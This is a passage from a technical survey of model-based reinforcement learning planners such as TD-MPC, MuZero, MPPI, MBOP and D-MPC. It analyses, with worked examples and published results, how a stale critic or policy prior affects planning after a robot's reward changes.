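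Lin and colleagues suggest that TD-MPC2 still does well on some tasks because lookahead reduces its dependence on value accuracy by at least a factor of γ^(H−1). At γ = 0.99 and H = 5, that factor is 0.96, a reduction of only 4 percent. A better explanation may be that the value function overestimates many states by similar amounts, so much of the error cancels when the planner compares plans. Errors caused by a change of goal are less likely to cancel.

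A longer horizon also makes search harder. The corridor agent has three possible moves, so there are 729 action sequences at H = 6 and about 7.6 trillion at H = 27. A sampling planner for a humanoid with 61 controls has to choose 305 numbers at H = 5 and 14,335 at H = 235. Planners that improve a single plan by following gradients avoid sampling such a large space. But Jordana and colleagues note that a longer horizon makes their solver more likely to get stuck in a local minimum, a plan that no small adjustment improves.

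Computing time rises at least in proportion to the horizon, as Bøhn, Gros and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021). For some solvers, it typically rises with the square of the horizon. A robot that must issue a command every few milliseconds may not have time to compute a longer plan.

### Experiments with different horizons

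Researchers have mostly tested different planning horizons using value functions trained for the current objective. These experiments show how well lookahead corrects ordinary approximation errors, which are probably less severe than the errors a value function makes after the objective changes.

Jordana and colleagues had a planner swing up a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go. With their learned value function as the terminal cost, the total cost fell from 4.57 at a horizon of 1 to 4.50 at 10 and 4.41 at 20. The total reduction was only about 3.5 percent because the value function was already good.

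A second test used 1,000 simulations of a robot arm reaching for a target and compared the arm's cost with that of a near-exact long-horizon controller. Longer planning horizons brought the arm's cost closer to the controller's. The same happened with a second value network, trained directly on near-exact values, so the remaining error came from the network's limited capacity as well as from the training method.

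A longer horizon helped less when a point had to move around an obstacle. With a ten-step horizon and no value function, the point got stuck in a corner of the obstacle, even though it was penalized for every step it spent away from the target. To get out, it had to move temporarily farther from the target, and the benefit of doing so lay more than ten steps ahead.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) tested MPPI at several horizons on families of related tasks, such as running at different speeds. A separate network infers the current task from recent experience and passes a description of it to the world model, the reward predictor and the critic. On new tasks from each family, MPPI scored plans either by predicted rewards alone or by predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate at the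 end of the plan. Longer horizons generally gave higher returns but took more computation. Adding the critic's estimate also generally helped, especially at short horizons.

The critic used by Nakhaei and colleagues receives the task description, so it changes with the objective and is not stale. Their results suggest that a stale critic would do the most harm to a short-horizon planner, which gains most from a good terminal value because it relies on that value most. They did not test this.

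Bøhn and colleagues found that planning further ahead helped only up to a point. In one task, a vehicle followed a path among obstacles whose reported positions became less certain with distance. Among fixed horizons, ten steps worked best. At five, the vehicle tended to stop in front of large obstacles, and a learned terminal value only partly prevented this. At longer horizons, it found better routes in principle, but the plans depended on unreliable information about distant obstacles.

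Their other task was to balance a pole on a cart while the cart followed a moving target. The planner had access to the target's future positions within its horizon, but the value function did not. Bøhn and colleagues partly attribute the value function's smaller benefit at long horizons to this difference. The difference resembles a mild form of staleness, in which the terminal value does not account for upcoming changes in the objective.

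They then trained a network to choose the horizon for each state, between 1 and 50 steps. It beat the best fixed horizon by about 4 percent on the cart and 8 percent on the vehicle, on a measure that included computation. But such a network also learns from the old objective, so after the goal changes it may choose a short horizon in states where the planner now needs a long one.

Longer lookahead can also help the value function learn, provided it is still being trained and not frozen. Jordana and colleagues found that their value network approached the correct values in fewer rounds of training when the planner that produced its training targets looked further ahead. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki and Lubars, 2021) proves that lookahead speeds up convergence and reduces the effect of approximation error in a related class of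 algorithms. It also shows that training may not converge without enough lookahead and enough simulated steps when evaluating a policy.

### Averaging over several depths

A planner can combine several horizons. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) scores each action sequence at every depth from 1 to H, adding the terminal value at that depth, and averages the results. It also uses a longer horizon and averages over several dynamics networks. With these and other changes, its agent matched the final performance of BMPC, an earlier planner in the TD-MPC family, with 57 percent fewer steps of experience.

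Averaging the H estimates makes the planner less sensitive to an error at any one depth when the value function is current. Evers and colleagues explain that averaging favours action sequences whose early parts stay valuable if the learned policy takes over after them. But if the value function is stale, that policy still pursues the old goal. The shallow estimates depend heavily on the old value, and a new reward on the last simulated step counts in only one of the H estimates.

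In the corridor, with both rewards equal to 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 6, the agent goes left under the ordinary score, which is 0.590 for the left plan and 0.531 for the right. Averaging over depths 1 to 6 changes these scores to 0.436 and 0.661, so the agent goes right again. With averaging, it does not turn left until H = 13. Tree search includes a similar average by design, since the scores of shallow leaves remain in the running averages after the search goes deeper.

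In a master's thesis, Evers (2026) proposes letting the planner choose its depth along with its actions, weighing expected return against uncertainty. EfficientTDMPC estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several networks. This disagreement can reveal states where the networks had too little data, but it detects staleness poorly because all the value networks were trained on the old reward and can give similar values that no longer apply.

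## How does an old policy prior steer the search?

A stale policy prior can keep a planner from trying good plans, even when no stale terminal value distorts their scores. Suppose the corridor agent on square 6 has the correct value function V_new but draws all its candidate plans from the old policy, which always walks right. Three steps left would score 0.590 and three steps right 0.314, but every candidate goes right, so the agent does too. If the agent drew its plans at random from the 27 possible sequences, a batch of 512 would almost certainly include three steps left.

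### Which plans a sampling planner gets to score

TD-MPC2 draws most of its candidate action sequences from a proposal, a Gaussian distribution with a separate centre and width for each action in the plan. After each round, it refits the centres and widths to a weighted average of the best sequences (*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, 2025). To speed up convergence, it takes the remaining candidates from the policy prior (*TD-MPC2*, 2023).

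The policy supplies a small share of the action sequences the planner evaluates. *MoDem* (2022) gives the share as 5 percent for the original TD-MPC. According to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), TD-MPC2 evaluates 512 sequences per round, 24 of them from the policy, keeps the best 64, and runs six rounds per decision. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses the same numbers but runs eight rounds.

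If random sampling can find good plans without the old policy, a stale prior does little harm to TD-MPC2. In that case, the 24 old-policy sequences score badly under the new objective and drop out of the best 64, which wastes 5 percent of the batch.

The danger is greater when the proposal centres on the old policy. Suppose a plan has five actions, each a single number, and the new objective requires each to lie more than two standard deviations from the old policy's choice in a particular direction. One sampled action meets this requirement with probability 0.023, and five independently sampled actions all meet it with probability 0.023⁵, about 6 in a billion. Six rounds of 512 sampled plans from that fixed proposal would find such a plan in about 1 decision out of 50,000.

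Refitting makes this much less of a problem, because the planner can move towards the plan over several rounds. If the score rises steadily as each action moves in the needed direction, averaging the best 64 of 512 sequences with equal weights moves the centre about 0.74 standard deviations that way in the first round. The width shrinks slightly each round, so later moves are smaller, but the centre has moved by 2.0 of the original standard deviations after three rounds and 3.6 after six.

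This depends on partial changes improving the score. A robot that has to jump a gap gains nothing from half a jump, and one that has to turn around may lose reward while it slows down. In such cases, other parts of the score determine which sequences are kept, and refitting narrows the proposal around those sequences. TD-MPC2 lets the proposal's standard deviation fall to 0.05. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, a command that differs by 1 from the proposal's centre is then 20 standard deviations away.

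A wide proposal covers the possible plans well on simple machines but not on complex ones. TD-MPC2 allows a standard deviation of up to 2 and plans three steps ahead. If the proposal is centred at −1 and the task needs +1 from every motor at all three steps, about 2 of the 488 random sequences in a round will reach it on a machine with one motor. With two motors, that falls to about one sequence in 130 rounds. On a humanoid with 21 motors, the search will essentially never sample the complete plan by chance.

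On a complex body, the old policy's few sequences can also strongly influence the search. Most random commands make a humanoid fall, so the 24 sequences that keep it upright may rank among the best even though they go the wrong way. Refitting then moves the proposal toward the old behaviour. Removing those sequences isn't clearly better, since they may be the only ones that keep the humanoid upright.

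Extra rounds of refitting help only up to a point. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) introduces a planner that divides each motor's range into 31 bins and searches eight candidate actions per round. With an unchanged objective, two rounds beat one on three humanoid tasks and on a wider set of 14 tasks, but four rounds brought no further gain. The paper suggests that too many rounds may concentrate the proposal and limit exploration. Each update is also small. It multiplies the chosen bin's odds against distant bins by about 1.65, so a bin to which a stale prior assigns a 1 percent probability would rise only to about 1.6 percent.

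The same paper found that Gaussian policies trained to copy the winning action of each search stayed wide throughout training, which it treats as a defect because wide policies make movements jittery. After a change of objective, though, extra width would help the planner reach actions that the old policy rarely took.

### How tree search divides its simulations

In tree search, the prior has a more direct role. At each node, every simulation takes the action with the highest value of a formula called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

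```
PUCT(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))
```

Q(a) is the average return found so far after action a, and P(a) is the prior's probability for that action. N is the number of simulations that have continued past this node, n(a) is the number of those that took action a, and c is the exploration constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried. In MuZero, an untried action starts with Q = 0.

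Suppose there are two actions. The old one has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5. The needed one has a prior of 0.01, and its true value is 1, but the search doesn't know that yet. With c = 1.25, the formula after 50 simulations gives:

```
old action:     0.5 + 1.25 × 0.99 × √50 / 51  =  0.67
needed action:  0   + 1.25 × 0.01 × √50 / 1   =  0.09
```

The bonus for the needed action grows with √N and overtakes the old action's score only after about 1,800 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues let c grow slowly with the number of simulations, which lowers that number to about 1,600. But they used only 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) used 10 to 150 in their baseline MuZero agents. None of these searches would try the needed action.

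MuZero's value scaling can make this worse. MuZero rescales Q so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, because returns differ greatly between games. If the old action's average is near the top of that range, its scaled value is almost 1 instead of 0.5, and the search doesn't try the needed action until after about 6,600 simulations.

MuZero generally picks the action with the most simulations, so trying the needed action once is not enough. If the first try correctly returns a value of 1, every following simulation takes the needed action, but that action needs about 1,800 more simulations to overtake the old one. If a stale value function assigns the result a value of 0, the search immediately returns to the old action. A plan that requires two unlikely actions in a row has the same problem at the next node, where the simulation count starts from zero.

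### Search as a trade-off between value and the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that this procedure approximately solves an optimisation problem. Let y(a) be the share of simulations that take action a. The search moves toward the shares that maximise

```
Σ y(a) Q(a)  −  λ × KL(P, y),     where λ = c √N / (A + N)
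```

A is the number of actions. The first term is the average value of the chosen actions. KL(P, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares differ from the prior, and it rises steeply when an action the prior favours gets almost no simulations. The penalty's weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the simulations roughly halves it.

Solving this problem for the two actions above gives the needed action's ideal share, depending on whether the search still rates it at 0 or has learned its true value of 1:

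| Simulations | Weight λ | Ideal share if rated 0 | Visits that share amounts to | Ideal share if rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 0.25% | 0.13 | 67% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.08% | 0.65 | 91% |
| 1,800 | 0.029 | 0.06% | 1.0 | 94% |

The penalty matters mainly because it delays finding out the needed action's value. If that value were known, two-thirds of the simulations should go to the action, even with only 50 simulations. While the action's estimated value is 0, its ideal share is less than one visit until about 1,800 simulations, which is when PUCT first tries it.

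Grill and colleagues therefore propose calculating the ideal shares directly and choosing actions at random according to them. In the example, this would try the needed action in about 15 percent of 50-simulation searches. A high value would also affect the agent's choice immediately, before visits accumulate. They trained agents this way on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with a fixed objective. Their agents did much better than MuZero at five simulations per move, but the two performed similarly from about 24 simulations upward.

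### Searching only a sample of the actions

When there are too many actions to list, the prior can exclude some of them entirely. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws K actions from the policy at each node and searches only those. The search can't choose an action outside the sample, however many simulations it runs.

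With K = 5, an action with a prior of 0.01 gets into the sample about 5 percent of the time. Sampled MuZero corrects for the sampling by replacing the prior in the PUCT formula. In the simplest version, each action's new prior is its share of the sample, so if the needed action is drawn once, its prior rises from 1 to 20 percent and the search tries it after about 10 simulations. But each node draws its own sample, so the chance that three such actions in a row are all available is about 1 in 8,500.

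The search can work well with few sampled moves when the prior is up to date. In Go, which has 362 possible moves, Hubert and colleagues came close to the performance of full MuZero by sampling 50 (K = 50). In Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few for efficient learning, but three nearly matched the full search. These agents kept training on the same objective, so their policies could learn to propose good moves, whereas a frozen policy keeps proposing moves suited to the old objective.

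Gumbel MuZero avoids some of these problems. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) starts from an example in which three actions have values 0, 0 and 1 and priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Even with correct scores, a search that tries only the two most probable actions gets 0, which is worse than the 0.2 the agent would average by sampling an action from the prior.

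Their method adds a random Gumbel number to each action's log prior and keeps the m actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing m actions from the prior without repeats. The search divides its simulations equally among these actions, discards the worse half, and repeats until one is left. The ranking combines each action's Gumbel number, log prior and scaled-up value.

In the two-action example, a draw of two different actions always includes the needed one. With 50 simulations and the settings for Go, the needed action gains 37.5 in the ranking from its higher value, while the old action gains 4.6 from its higher log prior, so the needed action ranks first.

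Sampling without repeats helps less when there are many alternatives. Suppose one of Go's 362 moves has a prior of 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01 equally. A sample of 16 moves drawn without repeats includes a particular one of those others about 4 percent of the time, compared with 0.04 percent when drawing with repeats.

Danihelka and colleagues prove that the action chosen by their method is at least as good on average as one drawn from the prior, provided that the search evaluates the actions correctly. This guarantee is weak after a change of objective because the search may evaluate actions incorrectly and the old prior may be a very low standard. In the two-action example, the prior's average value is 0.505, so an agent that took the needed action only 1 percent of the time would satisfy the guarantee.

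The assumption about values also fails if the terminal value is stale. If V_old makes the needed action's estimated value 0, the method reliably picks the old action and gets 0.5, slightly less than the prior would get without search.

### Loosening the prior, and what it costs

A programmer can weaken a stale prior without retraining it. Raising its temperature τ means replacing each probability P with P^(1/τ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which flattens the distribution. Root noise mixes the prior at the present state with random probabilities η drawn from a Dirichlet distribution:

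```
P′(a) = (1 − ε) P(a) + ε η(a)
```

MuZero uses such noise so that the search occasionally tries unlikely moves. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, set ε to 0.4 when training their agents. Another option is to change the starting value of 0 for untried actions. Gumbel MuZero uses an estimate of the policy's average value for these actions when it trains its policy, and a variant also does so below the root of the tree. Doing the same in PUCT would start the needed action at about 0.5.

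| Change in the two-action example | Needed action's prior | Simulations before its first try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | about 1,800 |
| Untried actions start at 0.5 | 1% | 99 |
| Temperature τ = 2 | 9% | 36 |
| Root noise, ε = 0.4, at its average | 21% | 10 |
| Uniform prior | 50% | 2 |

These changes seem to need few simulations because there is only one alternative to try. In Go, a uniform prior gives each move a probability of 0.3 percent. If one move has a value of 0.5 and untried moves start at 0, PUCT needs about 21,000 simulations before it tries another. Starting untried moves at 0.5 removes that delay, but trying each of the other 361 moves once uses almost half of an 800-simulation search and looks only one move ahead.

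A flatter prior also makes the tree wider and shallower. With four actions, covering every sequence of two moves takes 20 simulations, and covering every sequence of three takes 84. A 50-simulation search would not finish the third level, so it would depend more on the terminal value, which may be stale too. The extra simulations may also reach states where the learned model is inaccurate because the old policy seldom visited them during training.

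Root noise affects only the first action, which keeps the tree narrower. After that, the search follows the old prior again, so a plan that needs several unusual actions in a row remains hard to find. Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise can make a good prior worse, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Tamassia and Böhmer tested the effect of removing the prior from the search's selection formula. They trained AlphaZero, which uses the same kind of search as MuZero but with a perfect model, in 8-by-8 mazes with two walls, then moved the gaps in the walls. The goal stayed in place, so the layout changed but the reward did not, yet both the prior and the value function became outdated. Removing the prior improved results in some of the mazes. When both gaps had moved to the opposite sides, the search did poorly with or without the prior, and even a relatively large number of simulations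 barely helped.

The old value function still led the search toward the closed gaps. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so the search can repeat that move many times while the estimated value falls only through discounting, by 5 percent per step. More exploration did not help, and AlphaZero's best results came with the exploration constant c at 0 or 0.1.

Tamassia and Böhmer got near-optimal results even with few simulations by making three changes to the search. They set c to 0, which removes the prior's influence on which branch to follow. They also kept the relevant part of the search tree from one step to the next, and blocked any path that returned to a state the search had already visited. Without the blocking, success fell to nearly zero in the mazes with both gaps reversed.

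*Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) describes a planner that runs an ordinary tree search without the previously learned action values, then combines the resulting values with the old ones using an adjustable weight. The old values can bias the final choice, but they can't stop the search from trying an action.

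## What do tests on TD-MPC and other sampling planners show?

The closest controlled test of a stale critic in a sampling planner used four simulated robots. Keeping the old critic as the terminal value raised total reward under the new objective for two robots and lowered it for the other two. The TD-MPC papers test an easier case, in which the critic either receives the task as an input or keeps learning after the task changes.

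### One decision in TD-MPC

TD-MPC picks each action with the loop below, simplified from Hansen and colleagues' published version. The comments show how changing the reward affects each step.

```
z = encode(state)                     # learned partly from the old reward
plan = last plan, shifted one step    # old, but fades within a few steps
repeat for several rounds:
    candidates  = random variations on plan       # unaffected
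    candidates += sequences from the policy       # STALE
    for each candidate a₀ … a_H:
        x, score = z, 0
        for t = 0 … H−1:
            score += γ^t × reward(x, a_t)         # new, once someone replaces it
            x = dynamics(x, a_t)                  # learned partly from the old reward
        score += γ^H × Q(x, a_H)                  # STALE
    plan = weighted average of the best candidates   # depends on the mixed score
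carry out the first action of plan
```

The encoder turns the observation into a latent state, the list of numbers the planner works with. Training a new reward predictor on relabelled data updates only one of the system's five networks.

TD-MPC2 runs almost the same loop. With a three-step horizon and 512 candidates in each of six rounds, each decision uses 9,216 reward predictions and 3,072 estimates from the critic. The critic's estimates still dominate the score because they cover much more time than the predicted rewards. In the tests that *TD-MPC2* reports on DMControl, a standard set of simulated robots, each action lasts two simulator steps and an episode lasts 1,000, so a three-step plan covers 0.6 percent of an episode.

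Suppose the walking robot used to earn 1 per action at full forward speed, so the old critic predicts 100 in that state at γ = 0.99. The new reward is 1 per action for sidestepping at full speed. Over three steps, a plan can earn at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 from the new reward. A plan that keeps walking forward earns none of it but gets 0.99³ × 100 = 97.0 from the old critic. The planner chooses sidestepping only if it ends in a state where the old critic still predicts more than 96.9.

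Whether the robot sidesteps depends on how fast it could return to its old behaviour. Suppose it sidesteps at full speed from the first action and would then regain its forward speed in equal stages over k actions. If k is 5, the old critic predicts a value of 97.0 at the end of the sidestepping plan, and the robot sidesteps. If k is 6, the critic predicts 96.6, and the robot keeps walking forward. At TD-MPC's horizon of five steps, the robot sidesteps if k is 9 or less. There may also be plans in which the robot drifts slightly sideways without losing forward speed, and the planner would choose those over walking straight ahead.

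The old critic can also keep the old policy's action sequences among the planner's top-scoring candidates after the goal changes, because the policy was trained to choose actions that this critic rates highly. With a correct critic, these sequences would usually score badly and the planner would discard them.

### What the TD-MPC papers test

The critic kept learning when Hansen and colleagues tested moving from walking to running, but it stays frozen when the reward is swapped at run time.

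*TD-MPC2* trains a single agent on 80 tasks. Each task has an embedding, a short learned list of numbers that identifies it, which all five networks take as an extra input. The agent learns from 545 million steps saved from 240 single-task agents, with behaviour ranging from random to expert. The average score across tasks rose from 16 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 71 with 317 million.

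Some of the 80 tasks are opposites for the same body, such as running forward and running backward for a simulated cheetah. Swapping one task's embedding for the other's changes the reward predictor, the critic and the policy together, so none of them is stale. This only works for tasks the agent has trained on. If someone wrote a new reward by hand and left the embedding unchanged, the critic would still estimate the return for the old task.

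Picking the embedding of a similar task is also risky, because the distance between embeddings in TD-MPC2 reflects the body and the objects involved more than the goal. For example, the embeddings for opening and closing a door are close together, even though a critic for one task would mislead a planner doing the other.

For tasks outside the training set, *TD-MPC2* uses fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on the new task. The experimenters trained an agent with 19 million parameters on 70 of the 80 tasks, then fine-tuned all of its networks on each of the other ten. Each new task started with the embedding of a related task and no stored experience. After 20,000 steps (20 episodes in DMControl, or 100 in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks), the fine-tuned agents scored about twice as high as agents trained from scratch.

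In one of the ten tasks, the cheetah had to run forward, and the agent started from the embedding for running backward. The critic was probably very misleading at first, but fine-tuning also updates the critic, so the experiment measures how quickly the agent relearns. A planner with a frozen critic would not improve in this way. The benefit of fine-tuning varied between tasks, and the paper suggests that it depended on how similar the new task was to the earlier one and how well the agent had learned the earlier one. The paper did not test other starting embeddings.

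*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks and an agent called Newt, which takes a written instruction as input. Newt first learns from demonstrations and then practises all the tasks together. A user can describe a task that Newt has never practised, but Newt would be extrapolating its values for that task from other instructions. For unseen tasks, Newt relies on further training, as TD-MPC2 does.

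### Value errors that exist before the objective changes

A TD-MPC critic can be badly wrong even for the objective it was trained on, and an experimenter could mistake this for staleness. During training, the planner chooses the actions that the robot carries out, but the critic learns to evaluate the policy. Its training target is

```
r + γ Q(z′, π(z′))
```

where z′ is the next latent state and π(z′) is the action the policy would take there. Hansen and colleagues use the policy's action because running the planner for every training target would be extremely costly.

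The policy may favour actions that the planner never carries out. The data then contain no outcomes that could correct the critic's estimates for those actions. Because the policy learns to pick the actions the critic rates highest, it tends to settle on ones the critic overrates. Lin and colleagues attribute the large overestimates they measured in TD-MPC2 to this mismatch between planner and policy.

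After a change of objective, the critic's total error is the sum of the two problems:

```
learned value − V_new  =  (learned value − V_old)  +  (V_old − V_new)
                       =       training error      +        D
```

Only D comes from the change in reward. To isolate its effect, an experimenter could run the same planner twice under the new reward, once with the old critic and once with a critic trained the same way on the new reward. Both critics would have training errors, but only the old one would be stale.

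The training error is likely to be largest for unfamiliar actions, whereas D is largest in states from which the old goal was easy to reach, which the training data usually covers well. Penalising plans that depart from the training data may therefore reduce the effect of the training error but increase the old goal's influence on the chosen plan.

### The same planner with and without the old critic

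Wang and colleagues compared two planners that differ only in whether they use the old critic. They first used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, to train a policy and a critic for forward movement on each of four simulated robots. They then added a second reward for each robot, weighted equally with the old one.

Both planners roll the old policy forward through a learned dynamics model and add random noise to its actions, which gives 5,000 or 10,000 candidates per decision. They average the candidates with MPPI. Guided-MPPI scores candidates by the full new reward within the horizon and has no terminal value. Valued-MPPI uses the same score plus the old critic's estimate at the end of the horizon. The table gives the average total reward over 500 episodes. Its last column is for a policy that Wang and colleagues trained on the new objective with SAC.

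| Robot | Added reward | Horizon | Old policy | Guided-MPPI (no critic) | Valued-MPPI (old critic) | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | penalty for bending a hind-leg joint | 2 | 1,001 | 1,850 | 1,761 | 2,150 |
| Swimmer | penalty for bending the first joint | 5 | −245 | −149 | −206 | −4 |
| Hopper | reward for height | 8 | 7,253 | 6,121 | 7,244 | 7,825 |
| Ant | reward for sideways speed | 5 | 6,334 | 5,161 | 6,437 | 7,409 |

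Wang and colleagues also report the two parts of the reward separately. Subtracting the results for Guided-MPPI from those for Valued-MPPI gives the effect of the old critic:

| Robot | Change in old reward | Change in added reward | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | +47 | −136 | −89 |
| Swimmer | +42 | −99 | −57 |
| Hopper | +495 | +628 | +1,123 |
| Ant | +1,231 | +45 | +1,276 |

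The old critic increased the old reward on every robot, as expected, since it was trained on that reward. Whether the total reward rose depended on the added reward. On the HalfCheetah and the Swimmer, the old gait bends the joint that the new objective penalises. The critic steered the planner toward that gait, which lost more reward to penalties than it gained from speed.

The old and new goals come closest to being opposed in the Swimmer task. The retrained policy earns about 2 from the old reward, compared with 346 for the old policy. The best behavior it found under the new objective was to keep the joint straight and practically stop swimming. Guided-MPPI closed 40 percent of the gap between the old policy and the retrained one, while Valued-MPPI closed 16 percent. The HalfCheetah can run quickly without bending the joint much, and the critic did less harm there. Guided-MPPI closed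 74 percent of the gap and Valued-MPPI closed 66 percent.

On the Hopper, the old critic helped the planner avoid falling, which both objectives require. An episode ends if the robot falls and otherwise lasts about 1,000 steps. The average height was nearly the same with the critic (1.37) as without it (1.35), but the total height reward was much lower without it, which implies that those episodes lasted only about 870 steps on average. Valued-MPPI's average height and total reward almost equalled those of the old policy without any planning.

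For the Ant, too, the critic helped mainly with the old task. The Ant's sideways speed was 0.16 under both the old policy and Guided-MPPI and 0.21 under Valued-MPPI, compared with 4.31 under the retrained policy. Valued-MPPI's total reward was 103 points higher than the old policy's, but rewards varied so much between episodes that this difference could be due to chance.

For the Ant, the added reward makes up little of such a score. The old policy earned about 6.2 per step, so a critic trained with γ = 0.99 would predict roughly 620 for a steady run. Moving sideways at a speed of 1 for all five steps of a plan adds 4.1 points at the planner's discount factor of 0.9. If the planner discounts the critic's estimate in the usual way, a drop of about 1 percent in that estimate cancels the gain.

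A second explanation for the lack of change is that the planners could hardly depart from the old policy. The Hopper and the Ant, the two robots whose behaviour barely changed, had the narrowest search. Their random noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, compared with 0.017 for the HalfCheetah and 0.02 for the Swimmer. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, even the most extreme of 5,000 random variations would usually change an Ant command by only about 0.02.

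But small changes can add up over an episode. A third planner, Greedy-MPPI, also samples from the old policy but scores candidates only on the added reward, and it reached a sideways speed of 1.01 on the Ant. The narrow search therefore cannot fully explain why the Ant moved sideways so little with the other two planners.

Greedy-MPPI earned more total reward than Guided-MPPI on all four robots, and more than Valued-MPPI on all but the Ant. This is surprising because Greedy-MPPI ignores the old reward, which is still part of the objective. It probably does well because its candidates stay so close to the old policy that the robot keeps performing the old task anyway. Neither Greedy-MPPI nor Guided-MPPI could finish a lap in a racing game, a harder problem where Wang and colleagues had no access to the old critic.

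Guided-MPPI performed worse on the Hopper and the Ant when Wang and colleagues increased the number of samples. They attribute the drop to error in estimating the terminal value, which Guided-MPPI leaves out. A more thorough search can find plans that earn more reward within the horizon but leave the robot in a worse position afterward. A stale critic could cause a similar drop, since a better search would also find more of the states that the critic overrates.

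Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with old policies that had learned by imitating the first set. The old critic again helped on the Hopper and the Ant and hurt on the HalfCheetah and the Swimmer, although the differences on the HalfCheetah and the Hopper were small:

| Robot | Old policy | Guided-MPPI | Valued-MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −971 | −620 | −644 |
| Swimmer | −345 | −123 | −157 |
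| Hopper | 6,791 | 6,794 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4,169 | 3,042 | 4,322 |

The mismatch between planner and policy in TD-MPC probably matters less in the first set of tests, because the policy collected its own training data and the critic could learn from the outcomes of the actions it was evaluating. But the experiment didn't include a planner with a critic trained on the new objective, so it shows when the old critic is better than no critic, but not how much performance is lost because the critic is stale. None of the new objectives fully replaced the original one, and an old critic would probably do more harm if one did.

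### Replacing the old reward and dropping its value function

Two other planners have followed entirely new objectives, but without the old value function. The earlier one is MBOP, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, built to learn from recorded data without any further practice. It learns a world model, a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, and a value function that predicts the return over a fixed number of further steps. Its planner adds noise to the policy's actions and averages the resulting plans. The weight of plan n is proportional to

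```
exp( κ × R_n  +  κ_obj × R′_n )
```

R_n is the plan's predicted old reward, including the value function's estimate at the end. R′_n is the new reward summed over the steps within the horizon, with no estimate of what comes later. The constants κ and κ_obj weight R_n and R′_n, respectively. If κ is zero, the old reward and old value function drop out, and the new objective has no terminal value.

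Argenson and Dulac-Arnold used this setting to steer a four-legged robot forward, backward, left or right. The planner significantly influenced the direction, but the robot kept a bias toward moving forward. They attribute this bias to both the old policy and the old value function, but in their formula the value function has no influence when κ is zero. Unless the experiment used a different setting, the bias must have come from the policy or from another part that reflects the old data, such as the world model, which may have been less accurate for movements that were rare in the recordings.

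The robot could change direction, probably because MBOP searches much more widely than the planners in Wang and colleagues' experiments. For the robot's ordinary task, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold used noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is 160 times the value for the Ant. This noise let the planner try actions far from the old policy's choices.

Removing the old policy might reduce the forward bias, but only if there are enough data to plan without it. On the robot's original task, MBOP trained on 5,000 steps of recorded data scored 974 with the policy and 562 without it. With 500,000 steps, the scores were 995 and 994. On a HalfCheetah task with recordings of fairly good behaviour, the score fell from 12,851 to −334 without the policy. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold therefore suggest planning without the policy for new goals when data are plentiful.

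They also tested new constraints by keeping the old reward and value function and adding a penalty for violations. In one task, a cart had to swing up and balance a pole while staying on one half of its track. The planner kept the cart on the correct side and still scored above 750, compared with roughly 800 to 850 without the constraint. In the other task, a two-legged walker had to keep its torso below a certain height. The walker did so nearly 80 percent of the time and scored 730, while the best unconstrained score was 909.

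Argenson and Dulac-Arnold found that, at similar rates of compliance, the complete planner kept more of its original performance than versions with parts removed. But the penalty applies only within the planning horizon, so the planner cannot account for violations that its chosen path makes likely beyond it.

*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) describes D-MPC, a newer planner partly inspired by MBOP. D-MPC uses diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing random noise. One model proposes whole sequences of actions that resemble the recorded behaviour, and another predicts the states that would follow. The planner scores each sequence and carries out the first action of the best one. Unlike TD-MPC, it does not refit its proposals toward the high-scoring sequences.

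D-MPC's original score comes from one network that estimates the return from the whole plan and everything after it. Programmers therefore can't replace the running rewards and keep the old terminal value, as they could in TD-MPC's scoring routine. They can either blend the new objective with the entire old score or replace that score. Zhou and colleagues replaced it, so past behaviour still influenced planning only through the model that proposed actions and the effect of the recordings on the predictions.

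They trained D-MPC on recordings of a two-legged walker, then rewarded it for keeping its torso at a particular height h:

```
reward = 5 × exp( −(h − target)² / 0.001 )
```

The reward is 5 at the target height and 0.4 if the torso is 0.05 too high or too low. With a target of 0.9, the robot lunged forward with its head down. It balanced at 1.2 and jumped repeatedly at 1.4. Zhou and colleagues say that none of these behaviours appeared in the recordings. Replanning may have made the new behaviours possible, because the robot can follow the start of one familiar sequence and then switch to another.

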